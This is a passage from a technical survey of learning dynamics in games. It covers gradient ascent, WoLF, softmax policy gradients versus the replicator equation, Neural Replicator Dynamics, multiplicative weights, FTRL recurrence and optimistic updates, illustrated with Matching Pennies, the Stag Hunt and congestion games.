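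*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2016) extended the analysis beyond two players and found that complex dynamics become more likely as players are added. These dynamics are cycles or chaos in competitive games, and many stable rest points in games where payoffs are positively correlated. With many stable rest points, the agents converge, but their starting policies determine which point they reach, as in the low-temperature Stag Hunt.

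## Gradient ascent, policy gradients and Neural Replicator Dynamics

Cross learners, imitators and Q-learners learn the value of their actions by trying them or by watching others. An agent that knows the payoff table and can see its opponent's policy can instead calculate how its expected payoff varies with its own policy, and change the policy in the direction that increases the payoff. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013; first appeared in 2000) analyses what happens when two players, each with two actions, both do this.

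The row player's expected payoff is x·u₁ + (1 − x)·u₂. Its slope in x is u₁ − u₂, the payoff gap g, so the update is

x ← x + αg.

If an update takes x below 0 or above 1, the player uses 0 or 1 instead, which is called projection. As the step size α goes to zero, the rule becomes infinitesimal gradient ascent (IGA), dx/dt = g, which applies until x reaches 0 or 1. This equation is the replicator equation without the factor x(1 − x).

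Without that factor, an agent can start using an action it was not using before. Two agents who begin by always cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a gap of −2, so they start defecting at once and always defect after about 0.69 units of time. Under the replicator equation they would cooperate forever. Singh and colleagues show that IGA can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. A player's payoff is linear in its own probability, so if another policy would earn more, the slope points towards it.

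### When policies or average payoffs converge

The main theorem covers every game with two players and two actions each. If both players follow IGA, either their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or their policies keep moving while their average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium.

The proof depends on how each player's gap responds to the other's policy. Let s be how much the row player's gap rises as y goes from 0 to 1, and let s′ be how much the column player's gap rises as x goes from 0 to 1.

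| Game | s | s′ | Point where both gaps are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1), outside the square |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 3 | (2/3, 2/3) |
| Matching Pennies | 2 | −2 | (1/2, 1/2) |

When s and s′ have the same sign, the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, usually at a corner of the square. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every path ends at mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, the line x + y = 4/3 separates the starting points that lead to stag from those that lead to hare. If one agent starts by hunting stag with probability 0.9, the other must start above 0.43 for both to settle on stag, compared with roughly 0.35 under the replicator equation. The starting points that lead to stag cover 22 percent of the square, compared with 26 percent under the replicator equation.

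When s is zero, the row player's gap is constant, so its policy moves to one edge and the column player then adapts to a fixed opponent. When s and s′ have opposite signs, the paths are ellipses around the central point, and in Matching Pennies they are circles. Policies that start at (0.8, 0.5) circle the central point at a distance of 0.3 and complete a loop every 3.14 units of time. Circles with a radius above 1/2 don't fit inside the square, so players who start on one reach an edge, slide along it to its midpoint, and then follow the circle of radius 1/2.

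The row player's payoff in Matching Pennies is 1/2 + 2(x − 1/2)(y − 1/2). The product averages to zero around a circle, so the average payoff equals the equilibrium payoff of 1/2. But players with this average payoff can still be easy to beat. At the top of the largest circle, for example, the column player always plays heads, so a row player who also always played heads would win every round.

With a constant step size α, the circles become outward spirals, as they did for the replicator equation. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the centre by 1 + 4α². With α = 0.001, policies that start at (0.8, 0.5) reach the edge after about 255,000 steps, or 81 loops. Singh and colleagues extend the theorem to shrinking step sizes, such as 1/k^(2/3) at step k, but only sketch the proof. The squares of these step sizes have a finite sum, so the growth of the circles eventually becomes negligible.

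### Learning faster when losing

Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate*, proposed varying the learning rate, which makes the policies themselves converge. Under their "win or learn fast" (WoLF) principle, an agent takes small steps when it is winning and large steps when it is losing. It is winning if its current policy gets a higher payoff against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would.

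In Matching Pennies, the equilibrium policy always earns 1/2, so the row player is winning when x and y are on the same side of 1/2. Its gap pushes x away from 1/2 when it is winning and back towards 1/2 when it is losing. WoLF therefore slows every movement away from the equilibrium and speeds up every movement towards it. If losing steps are twice as large as winning steps, each quarter turn divides the distance from the centre by √2, and a full loop divides it by 4. Starting from (0.8, 0.5), one loop reduces the distance from 0.3 to 0.075.

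*Convergent gradient ascent in general-sum games* (2002) identified drawbacks in how IGA and its WoLF version converge. It proposed a more accurate WoLF rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium against a copy of itself or an IGA learner.

The principle is hard to apply in practice because an agent needs to know its equilibrium policy to tell whether it is winning. The practical algorithm, WoLF-PHC, therefore uses the agent's average past policy as a stand-in. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) also tests the principle in games with states, where its proof doesn't apply. According to *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics* (Abdallah and Lesser, 2014), WoLF-PHC fails to converge in a two-action game whose only equilibrium, as in Matching Pennies, is to randomise evenly.

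Abdallah and Lesser's weighted policy learner (WPL) can be used without knowing the equilibrium. It multiplies a positive gap by 1 − x and a negative gap by x. At x = 0.8, it scales increases in x by 0.2 and decreases by 0.8. In Matching Pennies, policies therefore move slowly towards the edges and quickly back towards the centre, much as they do under WoLF.

Abdallah and Lesser couldn't prove convergence because WPL's equations are nonlinear. Instead, they solved the equations numerically for 100 positions of the mixed equilibrium, with 157 starting points for each, and every path spiralled inwards. With two actions, WPL is identical to the Smith dynamics from the discussion of imitation, which leads to a short proof of convergence for Matching Pennies. Let w and w′ be the factors by which the two agents currently scale their gaps g and h. The effects of each policy on the other agent's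 gap cancel, so wg² + w′h² falls at rate w|g|³ + w′|h|³ until both gaps are zero, which happens only at the equilibrium.

### How a softmax slows learning

Policy gradient methods, the basis of much of deep reinforcement learning, usually don't adjust probabilities directly. They store a logit zᵢ for each action, convert the logits into a policy with a softmax, and move the logits up the gradient of the expected payoff. With ū for the policy's average payoff, Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ, the gradient gives

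dzᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

With two actions, z₁ therefore rises at rate x(1 − x)g and z₂ falls at the same rate. The softmax turns these changes into a change in the policy:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(dz₁/dt − dz₂/dt) = 2x²(1 − x)²g.

The factor x(1 − x) appears twice, once when the agent calculates the gradient and again when the softmax converts logits into probabilities.

An agent that doesn't know the payoffs can estimate this gradient from its own rewards. After playing action i and earning r, it raises zᵢ by αr(1 − xᵢ) and lowers every other zⱼ by αr·xⱼ. Cross learning makes the same changes directly to the probabilities, so its average change follows the replicator equation. The policy gradient passes that average change through a softmax, which slows learning a second time.

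The table compares three rules. The last column gives the time an agent takes to raise its probability of hunting stag from 1 to 50 percent when its partner always hunts stag, which makes g = 1.

| Rule | dx/dt | Factor at x = 0.5 | Factor at x = 0.1 | Factor at x = 0.01 | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient (IGA) | g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Replicator | x(1 − x)g | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 4.6 |
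| Softmax policy gradient | 2x²(1 − x)²g | 0.125 | 0.0162 | 0.0002 | 54 |

A larger step size doesn't remove the difference. At x = 0.01, the replicator equation runs at 4 percent of its speed at x = 0.5, while the softmax gradient runs at 0.16 percent of its own. If the agent starts at 0.001 instead of 0.01, the replicator equation takes 6.9 time units to reach 0.5 and the softmax gradient takes about 506.

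Bloembergen and colleagues explain that IGA can be so fast because its motion doesn't depend on the agent's own policy, as if the agent sampled all its actions equally often. They describe Cross learning as gradient ascent under the restriction that the agent has to learn payoffs from its own play, which gives it little information about actions it rarely takes.

The softmax gradient also affects the outcome of the Stag Hunt. If one agent starts with a 0.9 probability of playing stag, its partner only has to start above about 0.26 for both to end up playing stag. The first agent's probability is close to 1, so it hardly changes, which gives the partner time to adapt.

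In two-action games, though, the decline is as slow as the recovery. A softmax learner's probability of choosing an action takes as long to fall from 0.5 to 0.01 when g = −1 as it takes to return to 0.5 when g = 1. Softmax and replicator learners both retrace their paths in the same time if the payoffs reverse.

With three or more actions, the two rules can move the policy in different directions. In the example used for the Fermi rule, an agent plays three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their payoffs are 8, 7 and 0. The second action earns more than the average of 6.2, so its probability grows under the replicator equation. Under the softmax gradient its probability shrinks, because its logit rises by only 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16 per unit of time while the first action's rises by 0.6 · 1.8 = 1.08.

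### Why the replicator equation is steepest ascent

The gradient points in the direction that raises the payoff most for a step of a given length, so its direction depends on how one measures length. IGA uses Euclidean distance between probabilities. Raising an action's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 is therefore as long a step as raising it from 0.01 to 0.02, although the second change doubles how often the agent plays the action.

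The Shahshahani metric gives more weight to changes in rare actions. If a small step changes each probability by vᵢ, its squared length is

Σᵢ vᵢ²/xᵢ.

The steepest direction is the step that maximises the payoff gain minus half the squared length, Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ − ½Σᵢ vᵢ²/xᵢ, subject to the changes vᵢ summing to zero. Setting the derivatives to zero gives vᵢ = xᵢ(uᵢ − c), where c is the same for every action. The changes sum to zero only if c is the average payoff ū, which gives the replicator equation, vᵢ = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

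*Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022) shows that for small steps this way of measuring distance agrees with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily an observer can tell two policies apart from the actions they produce. An observer needs roughly 16 times as many rounds to tell whether an action's probability is 50 or 51 percent as to tell whether it is 1 or 2 percent. Machine learning researchers call steepest ascent under this measure the natural gradient. It produces the same motion whether the agent stores its policy as probabilities or as logits.

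The softmax policy gradient is also steepest ascent, but it uses ordinary distance between logits. Near an edge of the policy space, even a large step in the logits barely changes the policy. *Riemannian game dynamics* derives families of learning rules by varying the distance. One family replaces the weight 1/xᵢ with 1/xᵢᵖ, and p = 1 gives the replicator equation.

### Why only some games have a common potential

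*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) proves that in every game, each player that follows the replicator equation climbs its own payoff as steeply as possible under the Shahshahani metric, with the other players' current policies held fixed. The players together need not climb any common function. Each player's movement changes the others' payoffs and can lower them.

In a potential game, however, the players together climb the game's potential. For the Stag Hunt it is

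φ = xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y).

The slope of φ in x is 3y − 2, the row player's gap, and its slope in y is 3x − 2, the column player's gap. Under the replicator equations, φ therefore changes at the rate x(1 − x)(3y − 2)² + y(1 − y)(3x − 2)², which is never negative. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* traces this special case to a maximum principle of the geneticist Motoo Kimura.

Payoffs can fall while the potential rises. The potential is 1 when both players hunt stag and 2 when both hunt hare, although each player's payoff is higher when both hunt stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the potential −x − y − xy rises from −3 at mutual cooperation to 0 at mutual defection, while each player's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

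The average payoff does rise in a narrower case, where there is a single population and the payoff table is symmetric, so both members of every pair earn the same payoff. According to *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), the replicator equation then performs gradient ascent on half the population's average payoff.

Matching Pennies has no common potential, because no smooth function has slope 2y − 1 in x and slope 1 − 2x in y. The first slope rises by 2 per unit of y while the second falls by 2 per unit of x, and for a smooth function these two rates must be equal. The closed loops also rule out any other function that rises along every path, since its value would have to return to where it started after each loop. The replicator equations do preserve the sum of the KL divergences from even play to the two policies. This sum equals −½ ln(16H), where H is the product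 x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which stays constant on every loop.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the same geometry to describe training with automatic but imperfect checks of a model's answers. It writes the changes in probability among good answers as natural gradient motion along half the sum of their squared shares. This motion concentrates probability on a single good answer if a coefficient in the equation is positive, and spreads it evenly among them if the coefficient is negative.

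### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, set out to combine the replicator equation with neural networks. In terms of logits, the replicator equation is simply

dzᵢ/dt = uᵢ − ū.

The log ratio of two actions' probabilities then changes at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs, as in the replicator equation. In one step, each logit zᵢ should move to the target zᵢ + α(uᵢ − ū).

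A network computes its logits from shared parameters θ, so it usually can't move each logit exactly to its target. It can instead take one gradient step that reduces half the sum of squared distances to the targets:

θ ← θ + α Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)∇zᵢ,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. This update is NeuRD. The standard policy gradient is

θ ← θ + α Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)∇xᵢ.

Replacing ∇xᵢ with ∇zᵢ changes one line of a typical program, and the gradient no longer passes through the softmax. If each logit is its own parameter, NeuRD is the same as Hedge, a standard algorithm for keeping regret low. Hennes and colleagues use this equivalence to obtain guarantees for learners without neural networks. For example, these learners' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

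One of their two theorems relating the algorithms shows that the ordinary softmax policy gradient can also be derived from the replicator equation. One replicator step in the probabilities gives action i a target of xᵢ[1 + α(uᵢ − ū)]. The standard policy gradient update is then one gradient step in the parameters to reduce the KL divergence from the target to the current policy. It still responds slowly because a single step doesn't reach the target. The step changes the logit by only αxᵢ(uᵢ − ū), the difference between the target and the current probability, which is very small for a rare action. Reaching the target would take a change in the logit of roughly α(uᵢ − ū).

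The other theorem is that NeuRD uses a natural gradient from the policy to the logits and an ordinary gradient from the logits to the network's parameters. A full natural policy gradient would correct for the geometry of all the parameters at once, which requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. NeuRD avoids this inversion, but a change to the parameters may still alter the policy in other situations.

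The logit of an action that is always worse keeps falling without limit, so Hennes and colleagues skip updates that would take a logit outside a chosen range. The update also needs a value for every action, including those the agent rarely plays. In larger games, a critic trained on the agent's own play estimates these values, and it learns slowly about rare actions. Removing the softmax factor therefore makes the policy respond faster to the estimates but doesn't make the estimates more current.

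### How NeuRD performed

Hennes and colleagues start their experiments with Matching Pennies, where the learner earns +1 for matching its opponent and −1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads in the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails in the rest. After each round, the learner sees what every action would have earned. The best single action is tails, which earns 0.2 per round on average. Hedge's regret stays nearly constant however long the game lasts, while the softmax policy gradient's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

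When the learner is given a third action, forfeit, which always earns −1, Hedge's regret stays constant. The softmax policy gradient's regret now grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even with the best step size for each length of game.

A rough calculation for long games with a fixed step size shows why a useless action hurts the learner so much. While the opponent plays heads, tails and forfeit both lose and become equally rare. If each has probability p, the logit of heads rises at rate 4p and that of tails falls at 2p, so the gap between them grows at 6p. After the opponent switches, the logit of tails rises at 2p and that of heads falls at 2p, so the gap shrinks at only 4p. Recovery therefore takes about 1.5 times as long as the decline. Since the decline lasts for 40 percent of the game, the recovery takes up the remaining 60 percent, and the learner loses for almost all of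 that time. Without the forfeit action, the gap grows and shrinks at the same rate, 4p, and the learner recovers with 20 percent of the game left. Hedge recovers just as early with or without the forfeit action, because its logits change in proportion to payoffs alone.

In a biased version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, where rock's win over scissors is worth 3 and other wins are worth 1, the time-average of the replicator path converges to the equilibrium, but that of the softmax gradient path does not. In two-action games like Matching Pennies, both averages converge when the paths are closed loops, because under each rule some function of the agent's policy changes at rate g and returns to its starting value after a loop. This argument no longer works with three actions, because the softmax gradient weights each payoff by a changing probability.

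Hennes and colleagues also changed the value of rock's win from 20 to 0 and back to 20, running 1,000 iterations in each phase without resetting the policies. They measured NashConv, the total amount the players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other's policy stayed fixed. NeuRD's average policy improved on this measure in every phase, while the softmax gradient's average policy stopped improving.

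The tests with neural networks used three card games with hidden information. Players can distinguish 12 decision situations in Kuhn poker, 936 in Leduc poker and 2,124 in a five-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid for point cards. For each algorithm, Hennes and colleagues trained networks from 40 random initializations and reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations, again without resetting the policies. NeuRD converged faster in all three games and reached a lower final NashConv. It was also less sensitive to the strength of an entropy term that both algorithms used.

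That entropy term makes the network results weaker evidence for the theory. The equilibrium guarantee applies to average policies, and the average policy of a changing network is difficult to store. Hennes and colleagues instead used the entropy term to make the current policy converge, so their experiments test a modified algorithm. The experiments also compare it only with the softmax policy gradient, in games that are small by the standards of deep reinforcement learning. NeuRD later became part of DeepNash, a program that plays the much larger board game Stratego.

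## Regularized learning and multiplicative weights

Hedge, the algorithm that NeuRD reproduces when each logit is its own parameter, comes from online learning. This field studies how to choose well against any sequence of payoffs, even one that an opponent designs to do harm. Its yardstick is regret, the payoff an agent would have gained by playing the best single action throughout, minus what it got. If uᵢ(s) is the payoff of action i in round s and x(s) is the agent's policy, the regret after n rounds is

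Rₙ = maxᵢ Σₛ uᵢ(s) − Σₛ Σⱼ xⱼ(s)uⱼ(s).

A learner has the no-regret property if, for any sequence of payoffs, its average regret per round, Rₙ/n, tends to zero or below. Regret compares the learner only with strategies that play the same action every round. If an opponent in Matching Pennies alternates between heads and tails, a row player who wins half the rounds has no regret, although one who noticed the pattern would win them all.

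The obvious rule of always playing the action with the highest total payoff so far doesn't have this property. Suppose the row player starts with a half-point preference for heads, and the column player alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails. After each round, the action that would have won has the highest total, so the row player switches to it just as the column player switches away. The row player loses every round, while playing either action throughout would have won half of them.

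### Follow-the-regularized-leader

Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) prevents these jumps with a penalty. The agent keeps a score yᵢ for each action, the sum of everything that action would have earned so far, and chooses the policy that maximizes

Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ − h(x)/α.

Here h, the penalty, is a convex function that is usually lowest when all actions are equally likely, and α is the step size. A small α gives the penalty more weight, so the policy moves slowly. The agent needs to see or estimate the payoffs of the actions it didn't play. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that in continuous time, no matter what the other agents do, the agent's total regret never exceeds a constant, which is the largest value of h minus the smallest when α = 1. In discrete time, the best worst-case guarantee grows with √n.

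If the penalty is the negative of the policy's entropy, h(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ, setting the derivatives to zero gives yᵢ − (ln xᵢ + 1)/α = c, with the same c for every action. Solving for xᵢ gives a softmax of the scores:

xᵢ = e^(αyᵢ) / Σₖ e^(αyₖ).

A new payoff uᵢ multiplies the action's weight e^(αyᵢ) by e^(αuᵢ). This is multiplicative weights, another name for Hedge. The log ratio of two actions' probabilities changes by α(uᵢ − uⱼ) in each round, so in the limit of small steps

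d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = uᵢ − uⱼ.

Multiplying by xⱼ and summing over j gives the replicator equation, dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū). Multiplicative weights applies the softmax formula to total payoffs, whereas a softmax Q-learner applies it to average payoffs. A lasting difference in payoffs keeps widening the gap between totals, so multiplicative weights stops exploring without a schedule to reduce exploration.

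The Euclidean penalty, h(x) = ½Σᵢ xᵢ², leads to different behaviour at the edge of the policy space. With two actions, the chosen policy is

x = ½ + α(y₁ − y₂)/2,

cut off at 0 and 1. Between these limits x moves at rate g/2 in continuous time, which is infinitesimal gradient ascent at half speed. With more actions, the policy follows the projection dynamics, in which each action in use changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted mean payoff of all the actions in use. Take the earlier example of three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and fixed payoffs of 8, 7 and 0. The unweighted mean is 5, so the probabilities change at rates 3, 2 and −5, and the third action vanishes after 0.04 units of time. The mean then jumps to 7.5, and the second action starts to shrink.

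Under the Euclidean penalty, an action that has vanished can return, because its score keeps changing while its probability is zero. Suppose a row player in Matching Pennies starts with equal scores and the column player always plays tails. The score of heads falls behind by one point per unit of time, and heads vanishes after one unit. If the column player switches to heads five units later, heads is six points behind, and the row player takes another five units to start using it again. Infinitesimal gradient ascent would bring heads back at once, since it stores only the policy. Under the entropy penalty, the probability of heads falls to about 0.0025 but never reaches zero. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) point out in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that the current policies therefore determine the future ones under the entropy penalty but not under the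 Euclidean penalty.

### Cycles and recurrence

The closed loops in Matching Pennies follow from a short calculation. Under the replicator equations, ln x changes at rate (1 − x)(2y − 1) and ln(1 − x) at rate −x(2y − 1). Adding these, and doing the same for the column player, gives

d/dt ln[x(1 − x)] = (1 − 2x)(2y − 1)

d/dt ln[y(1 − y)] = (1 − 2y)(1 − 2x).

The two rates sum to zero, so the product H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant. Its logarithm is strictly concave and peaks at (1/2, 1/2), so each positive value of H below the maximum defines one closed curve around the equilibrium. Each curve contains no rest point, so the policies cycle around it repeatedly.

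Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show that FTRL in continuous time is Poincaré recurrent in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, one in which both players use all their actions. Poincaré recurrence means that the path from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often, where "almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume.

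The proof tracks the differences between each player's scores. These differences change at rates that depend only on the other player's policy, so the flow neither compresses nor expands any region of starting points. A second argument keeps the differences bounded. If x* is a player's equilibrium policy, the sum over both players of

maxₓ[Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ − h(x)] − Σᵢ xᵢ*yᵢ

never changes. With the entropy penalty in Matching Pennies, this sum equals −½ ln H. A flow that preserves volume inside a bounded region has to come back, because a set of starting points that never returned would keep needing fresh space of the same size. Henri Poincaré proved this in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity.

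The theorem holds even when the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of agents who play constant-sum games with their neighbours. It doesn't guarantee that paths close, because with more than two actions a path can return near its starting point at irregular intervals without ever repeating exactly.

In zero-sum games without an interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses. If the row player in Matching Pennies had a third action that always loses, the probability of playing it would tend to zero, while the probabilities of the other two would keep cycling. The players' strategies converge to a single point only if the game's only equilibrium is pure.

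### Averages converge while play cycles

Two agents who cycle forever can both have no regret. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, include a one-line proof for the replicator equation. Dividing the equation by xₖ and integrating gives

∫(uₖ − ū)ds = ln[xₖ(t)/xₖ(0)] ≤ −ln xₖ(0).

The left side is the regret for not having always played action k. If an agent starts with two equally likely actions, its total regret therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however long it plays and whatever its opponent does.

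In a zero-sum game, when both players have low average regret, their average policies are close to equilibrium. The players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so the sum of their average regrets equals the total they could gain by best-responding to each other's average policies. In Matching Pennies starting from (0.8, 0.5), the players' cumulative regrets are at most 1.61 and 0.69, so after 100 units of time they could gain at most 0.023 combined by best-responding.

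Hofbauer and colleagues also show that, at time t, each player's policy is close to a softmax response, at temperature 1/t, to the opponent's average policy. In Matching Pennies, the row player's log-odds have changed by exactly t(2ȳ − 1), where ȳ is the column player's average. On the loop through (0.8, 0.5), the log-odds never move by more than 2.77, so ȳ must lie within 1.39/t of one half. The average's distance from one half shrinks over time, but the row player responds to t times that distance, which stays large enough to keep moving its policy between 0.2 and 0.8.

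When the row player's policy is at 0.8, an opponent who always plays tails wins 80 percent of the time. On a loop that starts at (0.99, 0.5), such an opponent can win 99 percent of the time. The average policy is even between heads and tails on both loops, but it describes what happens to an opponent who meets the agent at a random time and can't tell where it is in its cycle. Someone who stops training and uses the final parameters gets the policy at just one point on the loop. To benefit from the average, they would have to compute and store it, or save many past policies and pick one at random for each match.

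Outside zero-sum games, low regret guarantees only that the joint frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over joint outcomes in which no player would gain by committing to one action in advance. In the Stag Hunt, if a coin toss decides whether both players hunt stag or both hunt hare, each gets 3.5 on average. A player would get 2.5 by always hunting stag and 3 by always hunting hare, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in some games, a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Even the averages may not converge. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with losses that outweigh wins, Hofbauer and colleagues show that the averages under the replicator equation approach either the equilibrium or a triangle around it.

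### What finite steps do

Multiplicative weights with a fixed step size doesn't stay on the loops. In Matching Pennies, one round changes the row player's log-odds by α(2y − 1) and the column player's by α(1 − 2x). Seen as a function of the two log-odds, −½ ln H is strictly convex and has slopes x − ½ and y − ½. The change in −½ ln H along the tangent is therefore

2α(x − ½)(y − ½) − 2α(y − ½)(x − ½) = 0.

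A strictly convex function lies above its tangent, so −½ ln H rises in every round and the policies move outwards, unless they start exactly at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + α²/4 per round. With α = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 555 rounds, or 4.4 loops. With α = 0.01, doubling takes about 44 loops.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. They extend the argument to agents with different or decreasing step sizes and to other FTRL penalties. The policies don't have to settle at the boundary. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, shows that if the equilibrium is unique and interior and the step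 size is small enough, at least two actions come arbitrarily close to extinction and recover above some fixed probability infinitely often.

A fixed step size also weakens the guarantee for the averages. Cheung uses the standard bound on average regret, 2α + C/(αn), where C depends on the starting policy. The first term doesn't shrink with time. An agent that knows the number of rounds n in advance can choose α in proportion to 1/√n, which makes both terms shrink at that rate. But Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that in zero-sum games where each player has two actions, the average regret of gradient descent with a fixed step size still tends to zero, even though the policies move away from equilibrium.

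Large steps can prevent convergence even in congestion games, where the replicator equation converges. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies two agents who each choose one of two links, where a link costs half the number of agents on it. The step size is equivalent to α = 10. If both agents choose the first link with probability x, that link costs x − ½ more than the second on average, so their log-odds of choosing it change by −10(x − ½). From almost every shared starting policy, the agents end up alternating between x = 0.86 and x = 0.14, because both leave the crowded link at once and crowd the other. When the two links have different cost functions, the same rule can produce cycles of every length, as well as chaos in the sense described in the first section.

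A linear variant of the rule avoids this problem. It multiplies an action's probability by 1 − εC, where C is the action's cost, instead of by an exponential of C, and then rescales. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that this variant lowers the expected potential in every round and reaches a Nash equilibrium in all congestion games from any interior starting point, for every ε that keeps the factors positive. In the example with two equal links, ε close to 1 takes agents from almost any shared policy to nearly even play in a single round. Both variants have the same regret guarantee, so regret alone can't predict which one converges. The exponential variant fails only when learning is very aggressive. In the symmetric game, even play becomes unstable for agents with a shared policy only when α exceeds 8, which is large enough for one round to change the odds between the links more than fiftyfold.

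### Optimistic updates

The outward spiral comes from reacting to where the opponent was in the last round. Optimistic multiplicative weights also takes account of where the opponent is heading:

xᵢ(s + 1) ∝ xᵢ(s) · exp(α[2uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(s − 1)]).

The exponent contains the latest payoff plus its change since the previous round, as if that change were about to repeat. In Matching Pennies, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one. Near the equilibrium, the squared distance to it is multiplied by about 1 − α²/4 each round.

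The current policies then converge, not just their averages. This property is called last-iterate convergence. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proves it for zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) removes the uniqueness condition and covers the wider class of problems in which one player minimizes and the other maximizes a smooth convex-concave function. The step size α must be below 1/(3L), where L measures how sharply payoffs respond to changes in the policies. In Matching Pennies, this allows any α below 2/3.

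Optimism also lowers regret. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), when all agents use the optimistic rule, each agent's total regret grows no faster than ln n, even outside zero-sum games. For ordinary multiplicative weights, *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) cites a construction with two actions per player in which regret reaches the order of √n.

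Orabona's theorem gives no rate, and convergence can be extremely slow. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the softmax. Near the edge of the policy space, changes in the scores hardly alter the policy, so each round reduces the distance to equilibrium very little. If δ is the smallest probability in a unique interior equilibrium, the KL divergence from equilibrium after n rounds falls roughly like exp(−e^(−1/δ)n), apart from constants, and no better dependence on δ is possible. With the constants set to one, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.1 slows convergence by a factor of about 3,000.

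Lazarsfeld and colleagues report a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that for any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which the agents could still gain a fixed amount by best-responding at the end. If we instead take the best pair of policies from the whole run, the gain available against it shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n in every game with two actions per player. But even the best pair can remain far from equilibrium when measured by KL divergence.

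### Added regularization

FTRL's penalty loses influence as the scores grow. Another fix is to replace each payoff uᵢ with uᵢ − T ln xᵢ, which keeps a constant pull towards even play. The added term is the same exploration bonus that appeared in the equation for softmax Q-learning, so the convergence proof of Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove applies in continuous time. In zero-sum games, the current policies therefore converge to a quantal response equilibrium at any positive temperature T.

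With finite steps, the pull has to be stronger than the outward spiral. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, it is stronger if α is below 2T/(T² + ¼), which is about 0.4 for T = 0.05. The table compares the rules near that equilibrium.

| Rule | Factor on squared distance per round | With α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 1 + α²/4 | distance doubles in about 555 rounds |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | about 1 − α²/4 | distance halves in about 552 rounds |
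| Multiplicative weights with exploration bonus, T = 0.05 | (1 − αT)² + α²/4 | distance halves in about 185 rounds |

The agents converge faster, but in games whose equilibrium isn't to play every action with equal probability, they settle on a quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but also weakens the pull toward equilibrium, so learning slows down and the steps must become smaller.

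### Which equilibria attract learners

Under the replicator equation, only strict equilibria attract all nearby paths. Flokas and colleagues prove that the same holds for FTRL without such repairs in continuous time, in any finite game and with either kind of penalty. Earlier work had shown the converse, that strict equilibria attract these learners.

The proof again uses volume preservation. In the space of score differences, an interior equilibrium is a single point. If it attracted all nearby points, a region of positive volume would have to shrink to zero volume, which is a contradiction. A pure equilibrium avoids this contradiction because the score differences diverge as the policies approach it. If a mixed equilibrium gives positive probability to only some actions, the same argument applies to the game restricted to those actions. For entropy-like penalties, Flokas and colleagues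 also show that every attracting set, including an attracting cycle, contains at least one pure outcome.

*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extends the equivalence to learning in discrete rounds with noisy payoffs, including when agents see only their own rewards. In this setting, strict equilibria, and no others, keep learners who start close enough nearby and draw them in, with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired.

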